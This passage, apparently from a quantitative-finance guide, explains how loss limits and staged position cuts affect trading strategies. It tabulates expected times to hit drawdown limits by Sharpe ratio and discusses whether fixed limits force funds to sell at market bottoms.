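A loss limit tells the manager to cut or stop a strategy once it has fallen a set amount from its peak. If returns are normal and the fund keeps its positions at a constant size, the average time before the strategy first reaches a limit L is

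(e^x − x − 1) / (2S²) years

with x as defined earlier. For a worthless strategy, it is (L/σ)² years. The table assumes 10% volatility.

| Limit | Sharpe ratio 1 | Sharpe ratio 0.5 | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 15% | 8.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 24.8 years | 8.8 years | 4.0 years |

A 10% loss limit soon stops nearly every strategy, including good ones. A 20% limit usually spares a strategy with a ratio of 1, but lets a worthless one run for four years on average. No loss limit can solve both problems, because it depends only on the size of the loss.

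Many multi-strategy funds make a team start selling once it has lost 5% and may close it at 7.5%, according to Hindustan Times. For a team with 5% volatility, those limits correspond to the first two rows of the table. If a good team with a ratio of 1 kept its positions unchanged, it would reach the 7.5% limit after eight years on average.

Such a fund can drop a team when it has a better use for the money, even without proof that the team is worthless. In November 2026 the quantitative hedge fund Engineers Gate parted with most of a team that combined systematic investing with company analysis. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reported that the fund's founder told clients the team's performance over 18 months had not been good enough. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an 11% chance of trailing government bills over 18 months, so a firm that judges teams this quickly will dismiss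 some good ones.

**Staged cuts** reduce the cost of a wrong decision. A firm might cut a strategy to two thirds of its size after an 8% fall, to one third after 12%, and to zero after 16%. The drawback is a slower recovery. After a 10% fall, a strategy at half size needs its positions to earn about 22% to return to its peak, compared with 11% at full size.

### Whether fixed limits force selling at the bottom

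The main objection to fixed limits is that they make funds sell after prices have fallen, often just before a recovery. In the strongest example, from August 2007, a fund that sold everything on Thursday missed Friday's 23.7% gain. If many funds use similar limits, each fund's sales can also push others over theirs. Funds that sell automatically when volatility rises sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*.

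Nobody can tell at the time whether prices have reached the bottom. Technology shares fell in October 2026 and again in November. Funds specialising in them lost more than 4% on 5 November alone, so those that had already cut their holdings avoided part of that loss. Some funds also lost money by buying shares back too soon, during a rally on 4 November.

A fund with borrowed money may not be able to hold its positions through losses. If it doesn't cut them early, its lenders can force it to sell later, as happened to Situational Awareness. Such a fund should borrow less and needs automatic cuts that begin well before its lenders would act.

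The objection is much stronger for a fund without debt whose clients can't withdraw their money quickly. When such a fund reaches the limit, it should stop buying and start a review within a few days, and sell only if the review finds a reason to. The review should first check for faulty data, then for losses at similar funds, and finally look at the information coefficient.

In either case, the firm should write down the limits, and who may change them, before the model goes live, because a manager who sets a limit during a drawdown can keep loosening it. The rule also needs a condition for restarting with a small amount of money, such as six months of paper trading in which the model's information coefficient is positive. To collect that evidence, the firm has to keep producing the model's daily list after the fund stops buying from it.
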